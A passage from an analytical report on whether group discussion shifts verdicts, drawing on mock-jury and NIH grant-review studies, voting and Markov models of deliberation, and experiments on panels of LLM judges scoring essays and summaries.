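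The 83% figure may also exaggerate the shift, because it leaves out juries that awarded nothing. Suppose three jurors would award nothing and three would award $100,000 each, so the median is $50,000. If the jurors who want to punish the defendant win the argument and the jury awards $100,000, the award is above the median even though none of them raised their figure. If the other side wins, the award is zero and isn't counted. So even if neither side had an advantage, awards above zero would tend to be higher than the median in divided juries like this one.

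A researcher could separate these explanations by capping awards for some juries but not others. If compromise on an open-ended scale causes the shift, the cap should shrink it. The researcher could also let some jurors see each other's figures without discussing them. If their awards rose just as much, the shift wouldn't depend on the arguments. The severity shift in dollar awards is well supported, but rhetorical asymmetry is only one plausible explanation.

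### What the critics dispute

Sunstein and four co-authors later collected this experiment and related ones in a book, *Punitive Damages*, and argued for moving decisions about such awards away from juries. Feigenson (2003) reviewed the book in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, accepting the severity shift as one of its striking contributions but objecting to how the researchers interpreted their results. Feigenson found that their wording, and their neglect of other evidence about real awards, often made juries look worse than the data warranted.

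Feigenson was more troubled by the standard they used to judge the awards. They relied heavily on the theory of optimal deterrence, which treats a penalty as a way to make companies take precautions that are worth their cost. Unpredictable awards are a serious fault on that view. But juries may also award punitive damages as retribution for conduct they find outrageous, a purpose the book ignored. Feigenson also pointed out that there is no reliable way to tell when an award is excessive. A jury that awards more than its median member wanted has drifted, but we can't tell from this whether it made a mistake.

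In another experiment in the book, mock juries considered four real cases in which courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages. Of all the juries, 58% voted to award them, as did 67% of those that reached a verdict. Like the comparisons between criminal juries and trial judges, this result doesn't show whether deliberation changed the jurors' minds.

The book disclosed that part of the research was sponsored by ExxonMobil, which was then fighting a large punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Business corporations also cited many of the studies in a brief to the US Supreme Court. Feigenson declined to judge the work by its funding, and disclosed that Sunstein had written a jacket endorsement for Feigenson's own book. The funding is a good reason to want independent replications, particularly of the explanation, but it doesn't show that the researchers misreported the juries'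 awards.

### Grant reviewers before and after a meeting

Grant review is closer to the work of most AI judges than a trial is, because reviewers score written work against a set of criteria. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three assigned reviewers usually score each application independently. The panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half, and all its members give each of those applications a final score. On the NIH scale, 1 is the best score, so higher scores are harsher.

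Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, compared the scores of 1,395 NIH applications before and after panel discussion. Scores became very slightly harsher on average, moving from 1.76 to 1.80 on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). After discussion, 51% of applications had worse scores and 45% had better ones. The final score was worse than all three assigned reviewers' scores for 12.5% of applications, and better than all three for 7.3%. Among applications from new investigators, the change wasn't statistically significant. Martin and colleagues suggest this may be because the NIH asks reviewers to take career stage into account.

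Discussion may explain little of even this small drift. The preliminary average came from only three reviewers, and an application that happened to draw three generous ones was more likely to reach the better half and be discussed. The final average included the whole panel, typically 20 to 35 reviewers. Because of regression to the mean, we would expect the added reviewers to give such an application somewhat worse scores on average, even without discussion. The difference between the two averages therefore combines any changes of mind with the effect of adding reviewers.

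These figures show no sign of polarization either. Polarization would have widened the gap between good and weak applications, but the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.32 to 0.24. A modest amount of polarization could still be hidden, because an average of 25 people's scores naturally varies less than an average of three.

A smaller study, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), allows a better comparison. The researchers recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and formed four panels to assess the same pool of 25 cancer research applications, using the NIH's current 1-to-9 scale. They published the three assigned reviewers' average scores from before and after each discussion, so we can see how the same reviewers' average changed.

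These reviewers scored more harshly after discussion. Across the 41 discussions with scores from both before and after, the average rose by half a point, from about 2.67 to 3.19, where higher scores are worse. The assigned reviewers' average got worse in 26 of the discussions, improved in 4 and stayed the same in 11. The overall average was lower after discussion (3.16) than before (3.47) because the earlier average includes the weaker applications that the panels never discussed.

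This drift is much clearer than in the real panels. A change of judges can't explain it, but regression to the mean could partly explain it. If three reviewers had been unusually generous, the rest of the panel would probably point out weaknesses they had missed, and the three would correct their scores. The discussion would have caused the change, but panels that discussed a random selection of applications might have drifted less.

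Pier and colleagues focused more on agreement than harshness. In every panel, the reviewers agreed more after talking. In two of the panels, the average gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. But the panels grew further apart from each other. For the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' scores rose from 0.71 to 1.31, although with so few applications the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

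For example, two panels began with the same average score of 3.0 for one application. In one panel the average didn't change. In the other, the three reviewers each announced a final score of 4, and the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application that had raised such serious concerns. One reviewer then changed to a harsher 5, and the other two immediately did the same. Discussion also made some scores more lenient. One reviewer moved from a 5 to a 3 after hearing a colleague describe an application's strengths, and admitted to having been too harsh.

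Pier and colleagues call such exchanges score calibration talk, because reviewers use them to work out what each number means. They counted 71 instances, lasting about half an hour in total across the four meetings. Panels that spent more time on it also converged more. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a correlation of 0.94, but with only four panels this is weak evidence. If the link is real, a panel can drift because its members have agreed on a stricter reading of the scale, even if they think no worse of the application. Forecasting one panel's drift from another's would then be risky, even with the same instructions and applications.

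These changes affect who gets funded less often than we might expect. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

### Do low scores pull harder than high ones?

Reviewers might be more willing to lower a score after seeing a harsher one than to raise it after seeing a more generous one. If so, a panel would become harsher even when its members disagreed symmetrically. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two real funding competitions at a US medical school, where 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals online. After giving a score, most reviewers saw a range of invented scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and could then change their own. The reviewers were anonymous and never discussed the proposals, so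 they could not be influenced by each other's arguments or reputations.

In a small re-ask control group, people saw only their own scores again and had the same chance to change them, but none did. This suggests that the changes in the main group came from seeing the other scores.

In these competitions, a lower score was harsher. Compared with reviewers who saw scores in the same range as their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Lane and colleagues call this a negativity bias. But the two groups differed in their initial scores, because reviewers who had given a very high score never saw higher ones, and those who had given a very low score never saw lower ones. People with extreme opinions may respond differently from people in the middle, so the fairer comparison uses only reviewers who gave middle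 scores, since they could be shown either higher or lower ones.

| First scores included | Fall after seeing lower scores | Rise after seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Middle scores | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Middle scores, comparing each reviewer's own responses | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Among the middle scores, the gap shrinks to 0.06 points, about the size of the estimates' standard errors. The gap is wider when comparing the same reviewer's responses to different proposals, but those estimates are less precise because fewer reviewers had scored more than one. It is also wider when measured from reviewers' own first scores, because reviewers who saw scores like their own lowered theirs very slightly. On that measure, middle scores fell by about 0.67 when reviewers saw lower scores and rose by about 0.51 when they saw higher ones. Low scores probably do influence reviewers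 more than high scores, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures imply.

Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 more realistic cases, in which the invented range happened to match the scores the other reviewers had really given. In these cases, 40 scores fell, 14 rose and 106 stayed the same. The ratio of almost three to one depends partly on how many reviewers saw lower scores and how many saw higher ones, so it isn't a pure measure of whether lower scores influence reviewers more than higher ones. But it suggests that a funder who let reviewers see each other's scores would have got harsher results.

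The reviewers' comments give some idea of why. In the second competition, where reviewers explained their decisions, 85% of the comments from those who had seen lower scores dealt with the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% from those who had seen higher scores. Reviewers who saw lower scores tended to go back and look for weaknesses they had missed, while those who saw higher scores were more likely to write that they stood by their judgment. Reviewers who see only a score can thus come up with arguments themselves, which makes it hard to separate the effect of persuasive arguments from that of social comparison.

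After discussion, grant reviewers tend to become harsher and criminal jurors more lenient, but the reason may be similar. An applicant has to convince a panel that a project deserves money, and a prosecutor has to convince a jury that a defendant is guilty. One good objection can badly weaken either argument, and discussion lets people hear objections they hadn't thought of, which hurts the applicant but helps the defendant. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied which side had to prove its case. It also doesn't fit punitive damages well, since the plaintiff has to make the case for punishment and the awards still rose.

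## Should discussion move the average verdict at all?

Deliberation made mock criminal juries more lenient and grant reviewers harsher. To tell whether such shifts need a special explanation, we have to know what a panel would do if neither side had an advantage. In the simplest model of such a panel, discussion can shift the judges on any one case, but these shifts cancel out over many cases. The panel's combined verdict can still differ from the average judge's, because combining verdicts by vote can itself change the result.

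### Voting exaggerates a shared lean

A majority vote can flag a message more or less often than a single judge would, even if no judge changes its verdict. Suppose five judges each have a 60% chance of flagging a message, and they vote independently. A majority will flag it 68% of the time. With nine judges the figure is 73%, and with 25 it is 85%. If each judge has only a 30% chance of flagging the message, a majority will flag it 16% of the time with five judges and 10% with nine.

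Majority voting lowers a panel's overall flag rate if the judges lean towards passing most of the messages, and raises it if they lean towards flagging most of them. This is one reason the majority in Hu and Qu's safety panels flagged fewer harmless items than the average judge did.

The usual argument for large panels comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, which says that if voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a similar result for questions with several possible answers. In a large enough panel, the most likely answer almost always wins, even if each judge chooses it less than half the time. Their guarantee needs more than $K/\Delta^2$ judges, where $K$ is the number of answers and $\Delta$ is the leading answer's margin over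 the runner-up. With two answers at 60% and 40%, that means more than 50 judges. If the most likely answer is wrong, a panel that large will almost always choose it anyway.

### Correlated errors weaken the effect

AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so extra judges add less than these figures suggest. The estimate that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones comes from a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

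$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as $n$ votes if the errors are uncorrelated and as one vote if they are perfectly correlated. In between, the effective number of votes never exceeds $1/\bar\rho$, however many judges are added.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of AI judges are, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent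 judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

In 51% of those shared mistakes, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels. A vote can't remove this shared bias toward contradiction, and we shouldn't expect a discussion among the same judges to remove it either.

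A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, however. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, but that member was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, so an operator could not easily have picked it in advance. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and found them equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was still right on 93.3% of one set of comparisons. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight models raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it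 does not predict how often the majority will be right.

Majority voting also exaggerates the average judge's leaning less when the judges' votes are correlated. If five judges each flag a message 60% of the time, their majority flags it 68% of the time when they vote independently, but only 60% when they always vote alike. Anything that makes judges vote more alike, including discussion, can therefore change the majority's flag rate even if the average judge's stays the same.

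Correlation also matters when testing for drift. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 cases, each judged by ten judges, and tested whether one set of answers was better than another. On one kind of task, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it treated each case as a single observation. An analyst who treats every vote as independent could likewise mistake chance movement for drift.

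### A panel with no reason to drift

Choi and colleagues also give a model of what happens when the judges discuss. Each judge has a belief, which here means its chance of giving each possible answer. The model stores this belief as a list of positive numbers, $\alpha$, one for each answer. A judge with 3 for "flag" and 7 for "pass" has a 30% chance of flagging. (Strictly, the judge draws its probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these parameters and then draws an answer from them, but the chance comes out the same.) After each round, every judge adds the number of votes it saw for each answer, $c$:

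$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Suppose five judges all start with 3 and 7, a 30% chance of flagging the message, and each sees all five votes, including its own. If three judges flag the message, everyone's numbers become 6 and 9, and their chance of flagging rises to 40%. If nobody flags it, the numbers become 3 and 12, and the chance falls to 20%. On average, 1.5 of the five will flag it, which gives 4.5 and 10.5, or 30% again, so the expected change is zero even though a single discussion can move the judges a long way.

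Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. Writing $p_{i,t}$ for judge $i$'s belief in an answer after round $t$, and $N(i)$ for the judges whose votes it sees, Choi and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}] = p_{i,t-1} \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} p_{j,t-1} = p_{i,t-1}$$

The condition is that a judge's belief matches the average belief of the judges it hears from. Copies of one model meet this condition if they start with the same belief and see all the votes. The theorem is about belief in the correct answer, but the update doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the theorem also applies to the belief that a message is unsafe. It also applies to marks from 1 to 5, because if the expected chance of each mark stays the same, so does the expected average mark.

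Even in this neutral model, the majority verdict can shift. Our five judges would flag the message by majority 16.3% of the time before the discussion and 17.4% after one round, although the average judge's expected chance of flagging is still exactly 30%. The judges have become more alike because they updated on the same votes, so majority voting exaggerates their lean against flagging slightly less. An analyst who compared only majority verdicts would see a slight harsh drift that no argument had caused.

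Choi and colleagues tested the idea with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, both small, old models, on seven benchmarks. The agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. This supports the theory, but it only weakly tests whether verdicts drift, because verdicts can shift without changing accuracy. Suppose a panel judges 50 harmful and 50 harmless messages and begins with 10 misses and 10 false alarms. If discussion removes all the misses but adds 10 false alarms, accuracy stays at 80% while the share of messages flagged rises from 50% to 70%.

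Some results don't look neutral. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote without debate was right 99% of the time. After three rounds in which every agent saw every answer, the vote was right only 67% of the time. Neutral movement should have kept the vote's accuracy at 81% or above. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller fall with a model of the same size on school mathematics problems, from 90.8% for one agent to 84.7% after a five-round debate. In the only benchmark that resembled an AI judge's work, agents had to pick which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. We can learn little from it because accuracy was close to chance with or without debate.

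### What breaks the balance

The neutral model assumes that a judge only counts votes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, let each judge also form its own critique of what it has read, which adds further weight to some of the answers. The expected belief then changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{\lVert\alpha\rVert + C}$$

where $\lVert\alpha\rVert$ is the sum of the judge's numbers before the round, and $C$ is the total weight that the critique and the votes add. The important term is $\delta$, the critique's expected weight for an answer minus the weight it would give if it simply mirrored the judge's current belief.

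Suppose the judge with 3 for flagging and 7 for passing writes a critique that adds a total weight of 2, split equally. A critique that matched its belief would have given flagging 0.6 instead of 1, so $\delta$ is 0.4. Five votes also come in, so the total weight becomes 17 and the expected chance of flagging rises by 0.4/17, from 30% to about 32.4%. The denominator grows each round, so the same critique has less effect each time.

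Liu and colleagues train models so that their critiques favour the correct answer. Without such training, critiques might favour one kind of verdict whether or not it is correct. Judges that tend to notice new dangers on a second reading would become harsher. The part of this effect that doesn't depend on the other judges should also appear in a control where judges are asked again without discussion.

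Confidence can also move the average verdict. Zhu and colleagues had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. They prove that belief in the correct answer then rises on average if confident answers are more often correct. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence more accurately. Without that training, the average verdict could move toward the side that sounds surer, whether or not it is right.

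Stubbornness has a similar effect. Suppose one judge has an 80% chance of flagging and numbers that total 90, while another has a 20% chance and numbers that total 10. After each sees both votes, the first judge's expected chance falls only to 79%, while the second's rises to 25%, so their average rises from 50% to 52%. The panel becomes harsher only because the harsher judge is more stubborn. Choi and colleagues extend their theory to agents that differ, but in that case a group-level quantity they call collective intelligence stays constant, not each judge's own belief.

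Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the neutral result with a rival theory from Hu and others (2025). In that theory, agents treat each other's responses as evidence about an underlying concept, and a single response that clearly fits the truth can raise everyone's accuracy. Yoa and colleagues argue that both theories are right under different conditions. Their own design deliberately breaks the symmetry by having one leader receive messages from supporters, so the leader's belief need not match the average of the supporters' beliefs.

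The model also requires a fixed list of answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list, and that agents who revise a story are not counting votes. AI judges that choose a label or a mark do have a fixed list, but only an experiment can show whether they count each other's verdicts as votes.

### Two switching rates

A simpler calculation makes no assumptions about beliefs. Let $q$ be the share of judges who flag an item before discussion. During the discussion, a share $a$ of those who passed it switch to flagging, and a share $b$ of those who flagged it switch to passing. The share who flag it changes by

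$$\Delta q = (1-q)a - qb$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1, so judges who pass an item are twice as likely to switch as judges who flag it. If 30% flagged it at first, the share flagging it rises by 0.14 − 0.03, or 11 points. If 80% flagged it at first, the share falls by 0.08 − 0.04, or 4 points. The verdict drifts in opposite directions with the same switching rates because, in the second case, few judges passed the item at first and could switch to flagging it.

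With constant rates, the share always moves towards $a/(a+b)$, which is two-thirds in this example. The share can drift even when the rates are equal. If both are 0.1 and 30% flagged the item at first, the share rises by 4 percentage points.

We therefore can't infer the direction of drift from switching rates alone. Suppose a panel gives 100 verdicts, 20 of them flags, and five verdicts then change in each direction. The total stays at 20 flags, even though a quarter of the flags became passes and only about 6% of the passes became flags, which could be mistaken for strong pressure towards leniency. Judges that answered a second time at random, with the same chance of flagging as before, would produce this pattern without influencing each other.

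The share stays the same from any starting point only if each switching rate rises with the size of the opposing faction. This happens if every judge has the same fixed chance, $c$, of copying a randomly chosen panel member. Passers then switch at rate $cq$ and flaggers at rate $c(1-q)$, so the two flows cancel, as in the neutral model of Choi and colleagues.

If large factions attract more than their proportional share of converts, the result is group polarization. For example, if passers switch at rate $cq^2$ and flaggers at rate $c(1-q)^2$, the change in the share of judges who flag the item is $cq(1-q)(2q-1)$, which is positive when more than half flag it and negative when fewer do. With a leniency asymmetry, flaggers would switch at a higher rate than passers when the panel is evenly split.

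### From an initial split to a verdict

Switching rates can depend on the split, so a forecast needs more than two numbers. In the 1970s the psychologist James Davis introduced the social decision scheme, a table with a row for each initial split and a column for each possible group verdict. Each entry is the probability that a group starting with that split reaches that verdict. We can make such a table from MacCoun's results for 59 four-person juries by turning the counts into shares. Of the juries that started with three votes to one for conviction, 38% convicted, 15% acquitted and 46% hung.

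If the only verdicts are guilty and not guilty, a panel's overall conviction rate is

$$P(G) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} P(k)\,P(G \mid k)$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability that $k$ of its $n$ members favour conviction at the start, and $P(G \mid k)$ comes from the table. Under a proportional scheme, a jury with four votes out of six for conviction convicts two-thirds of the time, and the overall conviction rate equals the average juror's. Under majority rule the same jury always convicts, which produces the exaggeration described earlier.

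The table records what groups do without explaining how they get there. Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, derives one from a step-by-step model of jury deliberation, as part of a method for estimating whether an error at a trial could have changed the verdict. In each round, one juror from each side is undecided and might switch. Each of the two chooses "guilty" with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k-1}{2n} + \frac14$$

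where $k$ is the current number of guilty votes. Half of the juror's choice depends on personal factors, which are evenly balanced, and the other half on the size of the faction for conviction. If both jurors choose "guilty", that faction gains a vote. If both choose "not guilty", it loses one. Otherwise the count stays the same. The process is a Markov chain, which means that the next step depends only on the current count and not on how the jury reached it. It ends when the jury is unanimous.

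In a six-person jury split 3–3, $p_3$ is 0.417. The faction for conviction gains a vote with probability 0.17 and loses one with probability 0.34, so the first change is twice as likely to favour the defendant. At 4–2 for conviction, $p_4$ is exactly 0.5, and a gain is as likely as a loss. If the steps continue until the jury is unanimous, a jury that starts at 3–3 convicts 21% of the time, and one that starts at 4–2 convicts 52%.

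The leniency comes entirely from the "−1" in the formula. Edwards doesn't count the wavering juror toward the strength of the faction for conviction because of the burden of proof and the evidence for a leniency asymmetry. If we replace $k-1$ with $k$, the two sides become equally strong. If we set $p_k$ to 0.5 at every step, faction size stops mattering and we get the proportional scheme.

| Initial votes (guilty–not guilty) | Faction size has no effect | Equally strong sides ($k$) | Edwards's model ($k-1$) |
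|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 17% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2–4 | 33% | 19% | 4% |
| 3–3 | 50% | 50% | 21% |
| 4–2 | 67% | 81% | 52% |
| 5–1 | 83% | 96% | 84% |

*Probability that a six-person jury convicts.*

Subtracting one vote lowers each juror's chance of choosing "guilty" by only 8 percentage points but cuts the conviction rate of an evenly split jury from 50% to 21%, because the disadvantage applies in every round. A bias that is barely noticeable in a single exchange could therefore produce a large drift in a panel that must keep talking until it agrees.

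Even with leniency built in, the model doesn't always make juries more lenient than their members. Edwards applies it to two versions of a trial in which the jurors heard different definitions of insanity. Under one definition, 64% of individual jurors favoured conviction, and the model gives twelve-person juries a conviction rate of 62%. Under the other, 76% favoured conviction and the rate is 83%, because the influence of the large majority outweighed the advantage the model gives to acquittal.

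### Does the model match real deliberations?

Edwards checked the model against 2,303 deliberations by real and mock juries, taken from 29 studies. The data included decisions about the death penalty as well as guilt, but not hung juries. Edwards fed each jury's initial split into the model, simulated a verdict, and fitted the same kind of curve to the simulated and observed verdicts. The curves were very similar, with a coefficient for the initial vote of 11.13 for the simulated verdicts and 11.78 for the observed ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

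The fitted curves suggest that the observed juries favoured acquittal, though slightly less than the simulated ones did. An observed jury was equally likely to convict or acquit when about 58% of its members initially favoured conviction, compared with 62% in the simulations. At an even split, the curve for the observed juries gives a 27% chance of conviction.

A model can match the overall curve and still be wrong about particular splits. Of 164 six-person juries that started at 5–1 for conviction, 136 convicted, 5 acquitted and 23 hung, so 96% of those that reached a verdict convicted. Edwards's model predicts 84%, while the version with equally strong sides predicts 96%. The advantage for acquittal may be real in close cases but almost disappear when only one juror holds out, and a constant "−1" can't represent that change. The check also isn't independent evidence of leniency, because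 Edwards built leniency into the formula after reading the research that reported it.

### Reasonable groups can move in either direction

Discussion can move the average verdict even when everyone reasons perfectly, although this report has so far treated no drift as the neutral case. *On the relationship between individual and group decisions* (Sobel, 2014) considers people who want the same thing but have different information. Each person recommends the best action given what they know, then the group pools all their information and chooses the best action. With no restrictions on how the information is structured, almost any combination of individual recommendations and group decision is consistent with perfect reasoning.

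Suppose three judges should flag a message if it is more likely than not to be harmful. Each puts the chance at 40%, so all three pass it. Whether they should still pass it after pooling their information depends on how they arrived at 40%.

Suppose three judges each see a 40% chance that a message is harmful. Whether discussion should raise, lower or preserve that estimate depends on how common harmful messages are and whether the judges noticed different things. If only 10% of messages are harmful, each judge must have found some sign of danger. If those signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds of harm by six, and together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 24:1. The message is then 96% likely to be harmful, and the panel should flag it although no judge did alone. If half of all messages are harmful, each judge must have found a sign that this one is safe, and pooling independent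 signs lowers the chance of harm to 23%. If all three noticed the same sign, they have no new evidence to share and should stay at 40%.

A group that goes further than any of its members, as some mock civil juries did, may therefore have reasoned well.

Rational drift can even be systematic. Suppose every judge puts the chance of harm at 49% in every case, so they flag nothing. They then pool their information and learn that about 4% of the cases are certainly harmless and that each of the rest has a 51% chance of being harmful. The panel now flags about 96% of cases, although the average probability of harm is still 49%.

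Discussion shouldn't move the judges' average rating if they are well calibrated both before and after it. When judges are well calibrated, about 30% of the messages they rate as 30% likely to be harmful are harmful, and the same holds for every other rating, so their average rating equals the true share of harmful messages. If the average shifts across a large set of cases, the judges must have been miscalibrated before or after the discussion. Labelled examples can show which, but flag rates alone can't.

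Comparing cases can rule out a little more. Sobel's *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (2006), an earlier version of the work, examines problems in which stronger evidence always calls for a higher action and each person's evidence is independent once we know the truth. Under those assumptions, if every judge gives essay A at least as high a mark as essay B, the group should not mark A below B, and a panel that regularly does so is not simply pooling information. The same assumptions place almost no limit on the group's decision about a single essay.

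A large shift among copies of one language model is harder to explain as pooled knowledge, since each copy probably has little information that the others lack. But the direction of the shift still depends on which judges switch, and how often, from each initial split in their verdicts.

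## What happens when AI judges discuss a quality score?

When AI judges discuss how good a piece of writing is, their average score can fall, rise or stay almost the same. The clearest fall comes from an experiment in which one judge was told to be strict and the other to be lenient. After they discussed each text, their average was much closer to the score a strict judge gives alone than to the score a lenient judge gives alone. Average scores on panels without such roles have mostly drifted very little.

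### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Song and colleagues had AI judges score 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. The Gemma and Qwen models had at most 27 billion parameters. Two people had already scored each essay for content, organisation and expression, and three people had scored each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

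The main panel consisted of two copies of the same model with different instructions. The strict judge was told to assume that the text had flaws and to give high scores only on clear evidence, while the lenient judge was told to recognise strengths and give the benefit of the doubt. The judges first scored each text separately, then revised their scores over four rounds, seeing each other's latest scores and reasons each time. The panel's verdict was the average of their final scores, so they didn't have to agree.

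Four other protocols help separate the possible causes of drift. The first is a baseline, a single judge with no assigned role. The second uses a strict judge working alone, which measures the effect of the strict instructions without discussion. In the third, two neutral judges discuss the score, which measures the effect of discussion without opposing roles. In the fourth, a strict and a lenient judge exchange reasons but not scores, which tests whether seeing each other's scores causes the drift. An appendix adds a lenient judge working alone.

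| Who gave the score | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict and lenient judges, after discussion | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 2.77 | 3.67 |
| Two neutral judges, after discussion | 3.25 | 3.96 |

*Average scores across all six models.*

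The strict and lenient pair ended 0.45 points below the single judge on essays and 0.10 below on summaries. Their scores were also less accurate, with the root-mean-square error (the typical distance from the human score) rising from 0.64 to 0.94 on essays and from 0.68 to 0.81 on summaries. The two neutral judges ended only 0.10 below the single judge on essays and 0.03 above it on summaries.

The single judge was already harsher than the human markers, so any push towards strictness was likely to increase the error. The lenient judge working alone had the smallest errors, 0.58 on essays and 0.50 on summaries, although it was slightly worse than the single judge at ranking the texts. A strict role can help when judges are too generous. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested strict instructions on two computer-science exams. On one, most models gave too many marks, and strict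 instructions tended to help the most generous models. On the other, no model was more than slightly too generous, and strict instructions made none of the 17 models more accurate.

### Does the strict judge have more influence?

After discussion, the strict and lenient judges' average score was closer to the strict judge's solo average than to the lenient judge's. On essays, it was 0.25 below the 3.15 midpoint between their solo averages, which is 80% of the way from the lenient judge's solo average to the strict judge's. On summaries, it was 0.12 below the 3.95 midpoint, or 71% of the way.

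We can also work out roughly how far each judge moved. On essays, the judges' final scores differed by an average of only 0.18, so each judge's average was within 0.09 of the pair's 2.90. The lenient judge ended at least 0.58 below its solo average of 3.57, while the strict judge ended at most 0.26 above its own of 2.73. Song and colleagues are right that averaging alone can't explain how far the scores moved toward the strict judge's.

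They attribute the problem mainly to the roles rather than to discussion, but the figures suggest that both are needed. On essays, the midpoint of the two roles' solo scores is already 0.19 below the single judge's score, and discussion lowers the score by a further 0.25. On summaries, the midpoint is 0.02 above the single judge's score, so the roles alone would have made almost no difference to the average, and the whole fall appeared after the judges began their discussion.

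The drift also varied between models. On essays, the pair's average score fell over the rounds from 3.08 to 2.45 with GPT-4o-mini, from 2.76 to 2.32 with the larger Qwen model, and from 3.06 to 2.79 with the middle-sized Gemma. It stayed between 3.50 and 3.57 with the largest Gemma and rose from 3.50 to 3.61 with the smallest. Growing agreement didn't necessarily mean lower scores, since the gap between the largest Gemma's two judges shrank from 0.47 points to 0.08 without their average falling.

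The error also depends on which model gets the strict role. On essays, it was 1.14 when the smaller Qwen was strict and the largest Gemma lenient, and 0.75 when they swapped roles. Mixing models changed the size of the error, but no mixed pair was more accurate than the best single judge.

### How much depends on the wording?

Song and colleagues say the lenient instructions had only about a tenth of the effect of the strict ones. They measured both effects from the human average, which was close to the lenient judge's score. Compared with the single judge's scores, the lenient instructions raised essay scores by 0.23 and the strict ones lowered them by 0.61. On summaries, the two effects were about equal, at 0.29 up and 0.26 down. So stronger initial instructions can't explain why the strict judge had more influence in the discussion of summaries.

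In the comparison on summaries, the single judge's instructions described it as "a strict and consistent evaluator", which probably lowered the baseline. This could also hide some harsh drift in the neutral pair, whose instructions contained no such cue. If leaving out "strict" raised the pair's scores and discussion then lowered them, the result could look like no change. The midpoint comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't use the single judge.

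On essays, the neutral judges' instructions also differed from the single judge's, for example by asking them to examine both strengths and weaknesses. Small differences like this could explain some of the 0.10 fall. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), longer and more detailed instructions lowered the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, with little change in overall accuracy. The fair baseline for a neutral pair is therefore the score the same judges gave before seeing each other's work.

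The discussion instructions were slightly lopsided. On essays, the lenient judge had to lower any score it had given without evidence, but the strict judge was told only that it "may raise" a score that was too harsh. On summaries, each judge was told more directly to correct its own excesses, and the drift beyond the midpoint was half as large. Two tasks are too few to show that the wording caused the difference, but a researcher could test this easily by giving both judges mirror-image instructions.

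The experiment also didn't test whether scores would fall if each judge were asked again without discussion. Shu found that many judges change their verdicts when just told to look again, so some of the fall might have occurred without a second judge. The printed instructions for the later rounds also don't explain what each score from 1 to 5 means, which could have changed how the judges used the scale. Having each judge review its own scores four times under the same instructions, without seeing the other's, could separate these effects from the effect of discussion.

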